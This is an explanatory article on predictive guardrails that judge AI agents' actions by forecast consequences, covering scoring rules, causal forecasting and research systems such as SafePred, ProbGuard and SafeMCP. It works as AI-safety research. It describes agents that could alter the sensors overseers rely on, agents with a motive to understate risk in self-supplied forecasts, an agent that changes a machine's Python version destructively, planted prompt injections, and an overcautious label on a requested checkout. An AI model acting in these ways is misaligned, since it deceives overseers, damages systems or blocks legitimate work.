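# Judging AI actions by forecast consequences instead of observed ones

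## What it means to judge an action by its predicted effects

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task by taking actions, such as running commands, changing files or sending messages. An overseer (a person, institution or system) decides which actions to permit and, during training, which to reward. The overseer usually judges an action by what happened after it, but can also judge it by a forecast of its effects. A forecast lets the overseer decide before the effects occur, without relying on sensors that the agent may be able to alter. The forecaster, which supplies the forecast, may be a simulator, a statistical model, a human expert, a betting market or the agent itself.

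Suppose an agent runs a company's servers. The disks are filling up, and the agent asks to delete old logs. The deletion would free space within seconds. But auditors will arrive in three months, and they may be unable to do their work without those logs. An overseer who looks at the servers an hour after the deletion will see free disk space and no errors.

In *SAFEPRED*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) give cleaning logs as an example of an action that looks reasonable at the time but does damage later. They also describe a scenario they observed, in which an agent setting up a Python project changes the Python version of the whole machine to get the code running. The change looks like a harmless upgrade, but it breaks package managers and system services that relied on the old version, and recovery can require reinstalling the system.

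Some harm of this kind is permanent. If nobody kept a backup, discovering the deletion in month three will not recover the logs. Delay is a problem even when repair is possible, because a busy agent may take thousands of further actions before the auditors arrive, and a training run that needs a reward for each action cannot wait three months. Learning by trial also means accepting whatever damage the trial causes. Finally, the overseer may have no reliable measurements. The agent in the example administers the machines that produce the disk reports and status pages, so it could alter the readings, and the deletion itself destroys part of the record that an investigator would later want.

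Observation still has one advantage over forecasting, because it can reveal effects nobody thought of. A forecast includes only what the forecaster could foresee, so an overseer who relies on one can judge an action sooner but accepts a new source of error.

### From a description of the action to a decision

The process starts with a description of the action. A forecaster can predict very little from "delete old logs" without knowing, for example, that the logs are more than a year old, that they are on billing servers with no backup, and that an audit is three months away. In the system of Chen and colleagues, the forecaster is a language model acting as a world model, which predicts what follows from a given state and action. It receives the current state of the screen, the proposed action, the task, a set of safety policies, the agent's most recent steps and the agent's current plan.

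The next choice is what quantity to forecast. For the log request, it could be the probability of an event Y, "the auditors cannot complete the audit because records are missing", which has a date and can later be judged true or false. Chen and colleagues use a looser forecast, in which their world model describes the immediate and longer-term effects in ordinary language and lists the policies those effects would violate. A fixed rule then converts the list into a risk score. This score can rank actions by severity, but it isn't a probability, so nobody can check it directly against how often things go wrong.

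The last part is the decision rule, which turns the forecast into a choice. Suppose the probability of a failed audit is 4% if the company deletes the logs and 1% if it keeps them, a failed audit costs $50,000, and the freed disk space is worth $500. One common rule blocks any action whose probability of harm exceeds a threshold, say 5%, so it would allow the deletion. Another rule compares expected costs and benefits. Deleting the logs adds three percentage points of risk, which comes to 0.03 × $50,000 = $1,500. That is three times the benefit, so under this rule the overseer should refuse. Both rules use the same forecast, so a bad decision can result from the choice of rule even when the forecast is good.

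Overseers use forecasts in three ways, and each is sensitive to different errors. The most direct is a predictive guardrail, which blocks an action before the agent executes it. The guardrail of Chen and colleagues scores every candidate action and lets the agent choose among those at or below a threshold. If none qualifies, the guardrail describes the predicted risks to the agent, which then revises its plan and proposes again, up to a fixed number of attempts. For blocking, the forecast only has to fall on the correct side of the threshold.

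An overseer can also use forecasts to choose between plans, such as deleting the logs, compressing them or buying another disk. For this, ranking the plans correctly by risk matters more than estimating each risk accurately. If a forecaster adds ten percentage points to every risk, the ranking stays the same, but a guardrail that uses those forecasts to block any action with a risk above 5% would block everything.

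The remaining use is in training, where the predicted value of an action replaces the observed result as the agent's reward. This use needs the most accurate forecasts, because training repeats the judgment many times and strengthens whatever behaviour scores well, including behaviour that scores well only because a forecast was wrong.

### Conditional forecasts and causal effects

The phrase "the probability of a failed audit if the agent deletes the logs" has two meanings. The first is a conditional forecast, P(Y | A = a), which is the probability of outcome Y among cases in which somebody takes action a. The second is the causal effect of the action, P(Y | do(a)), which is the probability of Y if someone imposes the action regardless of the reasons for taking it.

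Suppose the company has records of many past deletions, hardly any of which led to trouble with an audit. The engineers may have picked servers that auditors never examine. If so, the low rate of trouble reflects their careful choice of servers and is a poor guide to what will happen when an agent clears a billing server.

In *Testing Identifiability of Causal Effects*, Galles and Pearl (2013) describe the same problem in a production plant. A newcomer who will replace the plant's expert operator records the expert's actions and the plant's performance over a long period, but cannot see the readings on the dials the expert consults. The conditions those dials measure may have both prompted an action and caused the result, so the newcomer cannot tell from the record alone what the action did.

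Their definition of do(x) starts with a set of equations that describe the situation, one per variable. Each equation determines its variable's value from that variable's causes and from unobserved disturbances. To find the effect of setting X to x, the analyst replaces the equation for X with X = x and leaves the other equations unchanged. The causal effect on Y is the distribution of Y in the altered system.

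Galles and Pearl illustrate this with a garden sprinkler that runs more in some seasons than in others. Someone who sees it running can infer that the season is dry and that it probably did not rain, but someone who turns it on by hand cannot infer either, because doing so removes the equation that tied the sprinkler to the season.

An overseer deciding whether to permit an action needs to know its causal effect, but past records and betting prices most readily yield conditional forecasts. *Incorporating structural uncertainty in causal decision making* (2025) states that the two differ whenever the action and the outcome share a cause that the analyst has not observed or controlled for. Treating a conditional forecast as a causal effect can therefore reverse a decision.

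### Checking a forecaster

Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 4% of the requests to which it assigns a 4% risk end badly. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, made this comparison for 85 rain forecasts at the US Weather Bureau. When the stated chance of rain was below 20%, it rained 7% of the time. When the stated chance was 80% or more, it rained only half the time. The forecasts carried information, since rain became more frequent as the stated chance rose, but the high figures overstated the chance of rain.

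Calibration alone is a weak test. A forecaster that assigns every request a 4% chance of ending badly is perfectly calibrated if 4% of them do, but it doesn't help the overseer tell dangerous requests from trivial ones. Brier made the related point that forecasts near 0 and 1 are generally the most useful.

He also worried that a forecaster who knows how the grading works may "hedge" and report whatever figure will score best. A proper scoring rule removes that temptation. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) defines a scoring rule as a function that assigns a penalty to each pair of forecast and outcome. The rule is proper if forecasters minimise their expected penalty by reporting what they believe, and strictly proper if every other report gives a higher expected penalty. If the sign is reversed, the penalty becomes a payment, and honest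 reporting maximises the expected payment.

The best-known example is the Brier score. For a single event its penalty is (q − y)², where q is the reported probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. (Brier's original version adds the same term for the event not happening, which doubles the number.) If the true probability is p, the penalty is (1 − q)² with probability p and q² otherwise, so the expected loss is

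p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The term p(1 − p) does not depend on the report. It is the loss that remains even for a forecaster who knows the true probability, because the outcome is uncertain. The term (q − p)² is the added loss from a wrong report. It is zero only when q = p, which is why *Generating Probabilities From Numerical Weather Forecasts by Logistic Regression* (2009) calls the score strictly proper.

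For the log request, with p = 0.04, an honest report has an average loss of 0.04 × 0.96 = 0.0384. A false report of 0.20 adds 0.16² = 0.0256 to that loss, for a total of 0.064. It also changes the decision, since 0.20 is above the 5% threshold and 0.04 is below it.

Brier's example fits the formula. It rained on three of ten occasions. On his doubled scale, a constant forecast of 30% would have scored 0.42 and a constant forecast of 20% would have scored 0.44. Halved, these are 0.21, which is 0.3 × 0.7, and 0.22, which is 0.21 + 0.1². A proper score rewards knowledge as well as honesty. The actual forecasts scored 0.19 (about 0.095 halved), less than half the loss of either constant forecast, because the forecaster could partly tell wet periods from dry ones.

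However, comparing losses is fair only when the questions are the same. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (2007) gives the example of a person who believes an event has a 60% chance, says so, and expects a loss of 0.24. That is nearly four times the expected loss from falsely reporting a probability of 0.20 about the logs, entirely because the two events differ in how uncertain they are.

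When harm is rare, the Brier score barely penalizes a forecaster for ignoring it. Rounding the 4% risk down to zero raises the expected loss from 0.0384 to 0.04, a difference of 0.0016 that would be hard to notice in any realistic number of cases. The logarithmic score, which Waghmare and Ziegel also list as strictly proper, sets the penalty at minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, so a forecaster who said zero faces an infinite penalty if the audit fails. Waghmare and Ziegel note that different proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data, so an overseer who cares mainly about rare disasters has good reason to choose a rule that heavily penalizes missing them.

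### Early history

The idea of using forecasts of consequences to guide choices predates AI agents. In April 1996, the economist Robin Hanson suggested in *Policy Markets* that people bet on whether the United States would go to war, with all bets called off if Bill Clinton lost the presidential election. The price would estimate the probability of war if Clinton won. A second market, called off if he won, would estimate the probability of war if he lost, and voters could compare the two.

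Hanson also showed how to avoid calling off trades by using assets that pay out only if particular combinations of events occur. For example, one asset would pay $1 if the company deletes the logs and the audit fails, and another would pay $1 if the company deletes the logs, whatever the audit's result. If the first trades at 2 cents and the second at 50, the ratio of their prices gives a 4% forecast that the audit will fail if the company deletes the logs. In a decision market, the prices also determine which action the company takes.

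The Iowa Electronic Markets priced each candidate's chance of becoming the Republican presidential nominee and the parties' vote shares conditional on the nominee. In *Prediction Markets as Decision Support Systems*, Berg and Rietz (2003) used these markets to argue that such prices could support decisions such as a party's choice of candidate. Hanson's *Conditional Markets*, a set of slides about decisions such as moving troops, lists "decision selection bias", thin trading and traders with a motive to distort the price among the potential problems.

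The alignment researcher Paul Christiano applied a related idea to AI agents in a 2014 essay, available on Arbital as *Approval directed agents*. He imagined a human overseer, Hugh, and an agent, Arthur. For each possible action, Arthur estimates how Hugh would rate it after considering it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Hugh should rate one action above another if he expects it to have better consequences. Arthur is therefore predicting Hugh's prediction of the consequences, and neither prediction requires observing the action's results. The drawback is that Arthur will pass over a brilliant chess move if Hugh cannot see that it is good.

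In the essay, Christiano also warns about how to rate risky actions. Arthur must decide whether to drive across a bridge that he thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing, and he believes that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to all others, Arthur expects a rating of 0.99 for crossing, so he crosses. Christiano suggests rating the action on what was known beforehand, or punishing a wrong crossing very heavily and needless caution only a little. Similarly, in the log request, an agent rewarded only for being right most often would delete the logs, since the audit goes through 96 times in 100.

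### Questions for every method

The forecast could come from a language model or from the company's own records, but either source may be incomplete. A model trained on a great deal of text about servers may have no information about this company's audit, while the company's records cover only the deletions that its engineers thought safe.

A forecast can be checked against a result only if the overseer permits the action. If the overseer refuses the request to delete the logs, nobody learns whether deleting them would have ruined the audit. Even if the overseer permits the deletion, the result won't be known until three months later.

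A wrong forecast can benefit some of the parties involved. An agent rewarded for freeing disk space gains from a low estimate of a deletion's risk, while a compliance officer who would be blamed for a failed audit, and who doesn't pay for disks, gains from a high one. If the agent also supplies the forecast, a Brier penalty of 0.0016 for rounding 4% down to zero is unlikely to outweigh the reward for getting the deletion approved.

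## Language models that simulate what an agent's action will do

Language models can forecast the effects of many computer actions because their training text describes what commands, buttons and web forms usually do. An overseer can use a language model as a world model by giving it the state of a server and a proposed delete command. The model then predicts the resulting state without anyone running the command.

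People first used language models as simulators to test agents. In ToolEmu (2023), which is still used mainly for testing, a language model makes up the responses of the agent's tools, so testers can see an agent make a dangerous mistake without real damage. WebDreamer (2024) used simulation to help the agent choose its actions. It simulates the outcome of web actions in words and has a language model score the results (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026, *SeerGuard*). Since then, several teams have trained models specifically as simulators. WebWorld learned from more than a million interactions with the open web, and Qwen-AgentWorld (2026) simulates environments for agents in general. According to *JANUS* (Xiong, Hao and colleagues, 2026), Qwen-AgentWorld makes simulation possible at scale and also helps to produce stronger agents.

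Most of these simulators exist to help agents finish tasks. A predictive guardrail also has to judge whether the predicted state is acceptable.

### How SafePred turns a prediction into a decision

SafePred, a guardrail by Chen and colleagues, judges an agent's actions against written policies. Before the agent starts work, a language model extracts rules from the operator's safety documents and merges duplicates. SafePred adds one general policy that every action must serve the task. Its world model then assesses each candidate action in a single three-part prompt.

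The first part requires a short-term prediction of what will change on the screen and a long-term prediction of how the action will affect the whole task. The long-term prediction skips the intermediate screens and describes whether the action advances or stalls the task, whether it creates an irreversible obstacle, and whether it departs from the goal.

In the second part, the world model lists the violated policies, counting only the agent's own conduct. A malicious instruction on a web page is not a violation unless the agent's action follows it. The third part, which the world model writes only if there is a violation, is advice that names the policy, explains what would happen and suggests an alternative.

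The rule φ computes the risk score, r = φ(V), from only the set V of violated policies, so the likelihood of harm is not a separate input. An action with a 4% chance of causing a failed audit gets the same score as one with a 90% chance if the world model lists the same violated policies for both.

If no candidate passes, SafePred gives the agent this advice and has it try again. Chen and colleagues included this step because an agent without guidance may repeat the risky action.

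For the request to delete old logs, the process could run as follows:

1. The world model receives the state (a nearly full disk on a billing server with no backup), the action (delete logs more than a year old), the task (free disk space), the agent's recent steps and its plan. The policies say to keep records that an audit may need and to back up data before any permanent change.
2. The short-term prediction is that the folder will be empty and the disk will have free space. The long-term prediction is that the auditors will be unable to trace old transactions and that nobody will be able to restore the logs.
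3. The world model lists both policies as violated. Suppose the rule adds 0.4 for each violation and the threshold is 0.3. The score is 0.8, so SafePred blocks the deletion.
4. The advice suggests compressing the logs and moving them to cheaper storage. The agent changes its plan to "free space but keep all logs until the audit" and proposes to compress them.
5. The world model finds no violation in the new action. The score is 0, and the agent goes ahead.

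The outcome depends on what the prompt contains. If neither the policies nor the state mentioned audits, the world model would have to draw on general knowledge to predict them. The algorithm limits the number of attempts but doesn't specify what happens when the agent has used them all, so an operator would have to make refusal the default.

In one case Chen and colleagues describe, an agent was about to run a script with administrator rights. The world model predicted that the agent would type the placeholder "password" at the prompt, which could leave a credential in logs or scripts. After receiving the advice, the agent stopped at the prompt and waited for a person to enter the password.

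### SafePred's results

Chen and colleagues tested SafePred on two benchmarks, OS-Harm and WASP. The agent was OpenAI's GPT-4o, from 2024, and the world model was Qwen3-Max, a large model from Alibaba. OS-Harm consists of tasks in desktop programs such as Chrome, Thunderbird and VS Code. Some of its tasks contain prompt injections, instructions that an attacker has planted in a file, email or web page. In others, the agent may do harm through its own poor judgment. WASP consists of web tasks with prompt injections.

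The comparison covered four alternatives: no guardrail, a general safety warning in the agent's prompt, the full policies in the agent's prompt, and HarmonyGuard. HarmonyGuard checks the agent's outputs against the policies and gives corrective feedback, but does not forecast consequences. A language model judged whether the agent had complied with the policies.

| Guardrail | OS-Harm: complied | OS-Harm: completed task | WASP: complied | WASP: completed task |
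|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.0% | 22.0% | 54.8% | 63.1% |
| General warning | 95.0% | 16.0% | 77.4% | 54.8% |
| Policies in prompt | 92.0% | 17.0% | 89.3% | 61.9% |
| HarmonyGuard | 93.0% | 24.0% | 92.9% | 76.2% |
| SafePred | 99.0% | 35.0% | 97.6% | 97.6% |

SafePred made the agent both safer and more useful, by its developers' measurements. Much of its advantage probably comes from the advice and the new plan that follow a warning. Better detection of unsafe actions explains only part of it. When Chen and colleagues had each guardrail label recorded WASP steps as safe or unsafe, SafePred was right 90.6% of the time and HarmonyGuard 89.5%. Choosing the safest of several candidate actions played no role, because the agent proposed only one action at a time in these tests.

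SafePred's main purpose is to prevent delayed harm, but the evidence that it does so is thin. Chen and colleagues classed 44 OS-Harm tasks as long-term risks, including ones that involve changing file permissions or partitioning a disk. The agent complied in 93.2% of them with no guardrail and in all of them with SafePred, a difference of three tasks. It also complied in all of them when given the general warning, but then completed only one.

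The paper reports a 35% completion rate for SafePred on these 44 tasks, but that is the rate for the whole benchmark, and 35% of 44 is not a whole number. The other published figures imply that the agent completed 11 tasks with SafePred and 10 with no guardrail. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that existing benchmarks focus on immediate violations and rarely model gradual or delayed harm.

SafePred also roughly tripled the average latency and nearly doubled the average number of tokens (the units of text a model processes), from about 133,000 to 248,000. HarmonyGuard was about as slow.

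To reduce the overhead, Chen and colleagues trained a smaller world model, SafePred-8B, by distillation, which means training a small model to imitate the outputs of larger ones. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, on 1,575 predictions from three large models. With SafePred-8B as the world model, the agent complied in 94% of OS-Harm tasks and completed 23%. With the untuned models the team tried, compliance ranged from 92% to 99%. The training predictions came from OS-Harm itself, so this test is weak evidence of how well SafePred-8B would work on unfamiliar tasks. Using the small model reduced latency by less than a tenth.

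### Simulating every step or predicting the outcome directly

A forecaster can predict an action's long-term consequences in two ways. It can perform a rollout, predicting the next state, then the state after that, and so on. It can also predict the long-term consequences directly from the proposed action, as SafePred does.

A rollout shows how the harm would come about, so an overseer can examine each step. However, errors accumulate. If each simulated step is right 98% of the time and the errors are independent, a 50-step rollout is entirely right only 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 36% of the time. The forecaster must also predict what the agent will do at every later step, and each step needs another call to the model. Chen and colleagues add that an attacker or a change in the environment can introduce a risk at any stage, including stages the rollout doesn't reach.

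In the log example, thousands of actions may separate the deletion from the audit. A direct forecast can skip nearly all of them, because it relies only on the general fact that auditors ask for old records. But it has no intermediate states to check, so if the world model does not connect log deletion with audits, a reader cannot detect the omission from the output.

Rollouts are more practical when there are few possible states. *ProbGuard* (Wang and Wei, 2025), first released as Pro2Guard, uses a table of probabilities instead of a language model. Experts choose yes-or-no features, such as whether the stove is on and whether a household robot is in the kitchen. Each valid combination of features is a state, and software counts how often one state followed another in recorded runs. In the paper's example, the runs included 184 transitions from the state in which the stove was off and the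 robot was in the kitchen. The stove came on next in 31 of them, which gives a probability of 16.85%.

The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the present one. Let u(s) be the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state from state s. It is 1 if s is unsafe and 0 if no unsafe state is reachable from s. For all other states,

u(s) = Σ P(s′ | s) u(s′),

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. Solving these equations takes account of every possible rollout at once. Suppose past records show that auditors ask for deleted logs in 8% of cases and that staff cannot reconstruct them in half of those. The probability of a failed audit is then 0.08 × 0.5 = 0.04. ProbGuard intervenes when the probability of staying safe, here 0.96, falls below a threshold.

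Unlike SafePred's score, this number is a probability, so an overseer can check its calibration. But ProbGuard cannot predict harms that the chosen features leave out. For example, the deletion would look harmless if no expert had included "audit pending" as a feature.

Wang and Wei report that in household tasks, ProbGuard reduced unsafe behavior by 65.4% when it responded to warnings by re-prompting the agent, which kept 80.4% of its original task completion. A stricter version that halted the agent reduced unsafe behavior by 93.6%, but the agent completed fewer tasks than with re-prompting. In simulated driving, ProbGuard predicted violations up to 15.84 seconds ahead at a threshold that produced no false alarms. Each check took less than 50 milliseconds in the household tasks and about 100 milliseconds in driving.

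JANUS, the framework of Xiong and colleagues, trains a language model to make long-run forecasts directly. At each step, the resulting guardrail, VANGUARD, writes a short summary of what the agent will probably do next and what will result. It then uses the summary and the record so far to label the run safe, potentially unsafe or unsafe. It blocks the action only if the label is unsafe.

Xiong and colleagues illustrate the purpose with an agent that has set up a computer to render lighting for a video game and later plans to install a newer graphics driver to train a model. The new driver suits the training task but would break the rendering setup. A guardrail has to connect the two tasks to detect the problem.

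VANGUARD was trained on 75,180 examples from simulated agents and tools, with labels and summaries written by GPT-5.5. Half of the reward for each summary came from its similarity to what happened next in the recorded run, and half came from how well the model judged safety when it used the summary. A summary can resemble what happened and still omit the detail that the safety judgment depends on. Rewarding similarity alone doubled the average rate of harmful outcomes and cut the completion of harmless tasks on the AgentDojo benchmark from 68.0% to 35.1%.

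The main result, also reported by the developers, is an average attack success rate of 7.1% over four benchmarks. This is the share of test cases in which an attack succeeded or the agent acted unsafely. Six other guardrails averaged 23.0%, and the rate with no guardrail was 39.7%.

Xiong and colleagues also measured how much the forecasts help. On three of the benchmarks, the average attack success rate was about 17% with Qwen3-8B, the model they started from. Training it to judge safety without forecasting reduced the rate to 14.9%, and adding forecasts reduced it to 7.2%. Replacing the forecasts with summaries of what actually happened next lowered it to 5.2%, so adding forecasts helped more on these tests than making them accurate did. Each figure comes from a single training run, though, and the forecasts were much less useful early in a task. When VANGUARD could see only the first quarter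 of each run, the rate was 28.0%.

### Narrower forecasts at lower cost

Other designs save time by predicting less. SeerGuard, by Yu and colleagues, protects phone users from an agent that taps and types on their behalf. It first checks the user's instruction and refuses plainly malicious ones. For each proposed tap, it then predicts the next screen in words and labels the tap safe or unsafe. An instruction such as "Share the first image in the album" would pass the first check, but whether the tap is safe depends on what the image shows and who would receive it. Yu and colleagues chose text because generating an image of the next screen takes a lot of computation and adds little to a safety judgment.

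SeerGuard predicts only the next screen, so it would probably allow a deletion that causes harm three months later. Its developers report that it raised a combined score for safety and usefulness from 0.191 to 0.596 for an agent built on Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct. It also lowered a penalty score, which weights harm more heavily than needless refusal, from 0.347 to 0.135.

One of their training examples suggests how such a system can become too cautious. The user asks the agent to buy a white T-shirt, the agent proposes to press the checkout button, and the example labels this unsafe as an unauthorized payment.

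*SafeMCP* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) uses a one-step forecast to decide which tools an agent may have next. Its guardrail runs on the server that supplies the agent's tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to software. The guardrail predicts the state after the current action and classifies it as safe, unsafe or critical. In a critical state, nothing has gone wrong yet, but at least one available action could cause a catastrophic failure. SafeMCP blocks actions that lead to an unsafe state. If the state is critical, it allows the action but removes the dangerous tools from the agent's next set of options. For example, an agent that has just gained administrator rights on a billing server might keep the tool for compressing files but lose the one for deleting them.

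The formal aim is to offer only tools with zero probability of leading to an unsafe state. An overseer who counts a failed audit as unsafe would have to rule out the deletion even at a 4% risk. In practice, a trained model selects which tools to remove, and it makes mistakes. In one case from Wang and colleagues, a search for a guest returned an ambiguous result, and the forecast didn't account for the possibility that the search had found the wrong person. A second check caught the error when the agent tried to email sensitive access records.

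The SafeMCP paper reports that, on ToolEmu with GPT-4o as the agent, SafeMCP raised the safety rate from 0.42 to 0.99, while usefulness fell from 0.25 to 0.22. SafeMCP ran live, but most of the other guardrails were tested on recorded runs, so the comparison is not entirely even. SafeMCP also reduced the estimated cost of a set of ToolEmu runs from $2.42 to $1.50. The forecasts cost about two cents, and the agent made 382 calls instead of 584 because the guardrail stopped dangerous courses of action early.

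Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) present DreamGuard as a faster alternative to guardrails that reason in text. It keeps a fixed-size list of numbers that summarizes the run so far and, instead of describing the future in words, predicts how the list will change if the agent takes the proposed action. From the predicted list it calculates two scores, one for immediate danger and one for danger that is building up. It blocks the action if the immediate danger score is high and puts it on hold if the combined score is high.

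The second score is a direct forecast of long-run risk. In training, its target value is 1 at the first hazardous step, and for an earlier step, d steps before it, the target is

exp(−(d − 1)/ρ),

up to a maximum distance. If ρ is 3, for example, a step four places before the hazard has a target of e⁻¹ ≈ 0.37. The model thus learns to recognize early signs of trouble without simulating the steps in between.

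Lin and colleagues set the thresholds using runs known to be safe. They record the highest score in each run and place the threshold so that only a chosen share of safe runs would exceed it. With 99 safe runs and a target of 5% false alarms, the threshold is the fifth-highest of the 99 recorded scores. This controls false alarms only if future runs resemble the ones used to set the threshold.

Lin and colleagues report that DreamGuard intervened before the first hazardous step in 96.3% of unsafe runs on SafetyDrift, the benchmark that supplied the training data and thresholds, and raised false alarms on 3.7% of safe runs. The detection rates in that test are all multiples of 1/27, which suggests a small test set. On AgentDojo, with the same thresholds, the false-alarm rate was 29.4%.

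DreamGuard averages 25 milliseconds per check, fast enough to examine every action of an agent that acts frequently. The tradeoff is that it gives the overseer scores without explanations and gives the agent no advice on what to do instead.

Lin and colleagues also ran SafePred on their four benchmarks. Each check took 7 to 19 seconds, and SafePred flagged 15% to 38% of the unsafe runs. These figures come from a competing team and measure only detection, not the advice and replanning that follow a SafePred warning. They are still hard to reconcile with the near-perfect compliance that Chen and colleagues reported.

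## How accurate simulated consequences are, and whether they change what agents do

Developers of predictive guardrails mostly report how often the guarded agent behaved safely. That figure can rise because the forecasts were right or because the guardrail stopped the agent from doing much at all. To tell which, researchers have to score the forecasts separately, then alter them to see whether the agent behaves differently.

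### Where text simulators hold up

*From Word to World* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured how well language models predict the next state in five text environments: a household (ALFWorld), science tasks (SciWorld), text adventure games (TextWorld), an online shop (WebShop) and a collection of software tools (StableToolBench). A prediction counted as correct only if it matched the environment's real response exactly.

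| Environment | Claude Sonnet 4.5, three examples | Qwen2.5-7B, trained on recorded runs | Consistency ratio of the trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 77.0% | 99.9% | 0.96 |
| SciWorld | 73.1% | 98.6% | 0.91 |
| TextWorld | 49.1% | 70.6% | 0.92 |
| WebShop | 56.7% | 79.1% | 0.67 |
| StableToolBench | 0.0% | 48.9% | not tested |

The last column covers long runs, in which an agent works through a whole task inside the simulator and the researchers then replay its actions in the real environment. The consistency ratio is the success rate of these replayed actions divided by the agent's success rate when it works directly in the real environment.

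In the first three environments, errors did less damage than the per-step accuracy would lead one to expect. If errors were independent, 98.6% accuracy per step would leave only about half of 50-step rollouts free of mistakes. Yet plans made in the simulated SciWorld kept about 91% of their normal success rate. The runs may have been shorter than 50 steps, and many wrong details make no difference to the result.

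WebShop was harder because no simulator can predict what a shop's search page will return. When Li and colleagues started the simulation from real search results, the ratio for a GPT-4o agent rose from 0.56 to nearly 1. Similarly, with the request to delete old logs, a simulator can easily predict what a delete command does to a folder, but it can't predict what the auditors will ask for unless someone supplies that information.

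The simulators also did worse with agents unlike the one that produced their training data. In SciWorld, a simulator trained only on GPT-4o's runs had a ratio of 0.49 for the weaker GPT-4o-mini. Training on the same number of runs from four different agents raised it to 0.81. This is a problem for an overseer, because an agent about to cause harm may well be acting in ways that the recorded runs do not contain.

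One of their experiments resembles a guardrail. A WebShop task ends at checkout and the agent cannot undo the purchase, so the agent simulated the checkout first and bought the product only if the simulator predicted success. All seven agents completed more tasks this way. GPT-4o's success rate rose from 29.4% to 36.7% with up to 50 checks per task. GPT-5's rose from 51.0% to 53.3% with up to two checks, but only to 51.5% with up to 50. The experiment measured whether the agent bought the right product, so the result is encouraging for irreversible actions in general but provides little evidence about safety rules.

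### Forecasting risk several actions ahead

*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can foresee violations of safety rules in two environments. HarnessAudit, from *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026), consists of digital workflows with rules about which tools an agent may use, which resources it may access and where information may flow. IS-Bench consists of simulated household tasks with physical hazards.

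The team gave seven models the beginning of a recorded run and the agent's next action. Each model had to say whether that action would break a rule, and whether particular later actions would. The questions covered up to five actions after the current one in HarnessAudit and up to two in IS-Bench.

Accuracy is a poor measure of these forecasts. If 5% of actions are risky, a forecaster that calls everything safe is 95% accurate but misses every risky one. The useful measure is recall, the share of risky actions that the forecaster flags. Several models lost much of their recall after the first action while their accuracy stayed fairly steady. For Qwen3.5-27B in HarnessAudit, recall at every later step was below its first-step value, whether the model forecast each step directly or simulated the steps in between. The decline was uneven. Qwen-AgentWorld, a model trained as a simulator, lost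 comparatively little recall when it forecast directly.

Part of this loss arises because the forecaster has to guess what the agent will choose to do, which has little to do with foreseeing consequences. It must predict whether the fifth action from now will break a rule, but the recorded run contains only one of many possible continuations. The test also leaves out delayed harm like that in the log example.

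### Optional advice and an enforced gate

Zhao and colleagues then ran live agents in three settings. With no prediction, the agent acted on its own judgment. With optional advice, it could consult a world model about a planned action and was free to ignore the answer. With an enforced gate, the world model checked each eligible action before execution, and the agent had to revise any action the gate blocked. In the main comparison, the same language model served as both agent and forecaster.

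The table gives two scores for HarnessAudit, safety adherence and then task completion, each out of 100. Adherence starts at full marks and loses points for violations of the tool, resource and information rules, so it is not the percentage of safe tasks.

| Agent | No prediction | Optional advice | Enforced gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 / 83.6 | 73.4 / 84.4 | 85.1 / 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 / 88.1 | 70.1 / 88.2 | 72.2 / 88.2 |
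| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 / 85.7 | 62.5 / 84.2 | 74.5 / 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 / 89.8 | 75.1 / 83.3 | 78.3 / 85.2 |

The gate raised adherence for all four agents, which the paper's title rather obscures. Optional advice had no consistent effect. Some of these differences are probably noise, since the paper's three no-prediction scores for Qwen3.5-27B range from 76.8 to 78.8. The drop in Qwen's adherence under optional advice seems less likely to be noise, because adherence also fell by five to six points when Gemini-3.7-Flash or DeepSeek-V4-Flash supplied the forecasts. With those two forecasters, the gate still raised Qwen's adherence, but by three to four points instead of eight.

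In the household tasks, the gate did not reliably help. The share of runs confirmed as both successful and safe rose from 20.4% to 33.0% for Gemini but fell for the other three agents, most of all for GLM (from 28.3% to 21.2%).

The gate also raised the average number of tokens per task on digital workflows from about 135,000 to 850,000, or 6.3 times as many. On household tasks the increase was about threefold. The extra tokens come from the forecasts, from repeating the history and the rules in each request, and from the agent's new attempts after a block.

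### Agents that ignore or misread a simulator

Agents could choose whether to consult the world model, and in most runs they didn't, so it couldn't help them. In HarnessAudit they consulted it at least once in 25% to 47% of runs. In the household tasks they did so in at most 16% of runs, and GPT-5.6-Terra never did. The HarnessAudit agents usually changed their next action after a consultation, but for each agent, Zhao and colleagues recorded a correction from unsafe to safe in at most 20% of the cases they counted.

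Some agents used the forecast as reassurance. In one run, an agent prepared a compliance report and asked for a forecast before filing it. The world model predicted no violation because it found no personal data in the report, no overreach in resource use and no unauthorized tool calls. The agent took this as confirmation and filed the report unchanged, but the benchmark recorded a breach of a rule about access to a neighbouring case.

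Better forecasts might not fix this. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) gave agents an error-free simulator that was an exact copy of the environment. The agents were nine vision-language models, the newest being GPT-5 (2025). They had to cross a frozen lake without falling in, navigate rooms, move objects with a robot arm, and solve box-pushing puzzles.

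With the simulator available, average success fell for six of the nine models, stayed the same for one and rose by one or two percentage points for GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. Calling the simulator more often did not in itself improve performance. Llama-4-Maverick called it in more than 99% of cases, and its success rate dropped from 35% to 27%. GPT-5 called it in 21% of cases, and its success rate on the frozen lake task rose from 77% to 89%. When the researchers required every agent to simulate before acting, average performance fell on all four tasks.

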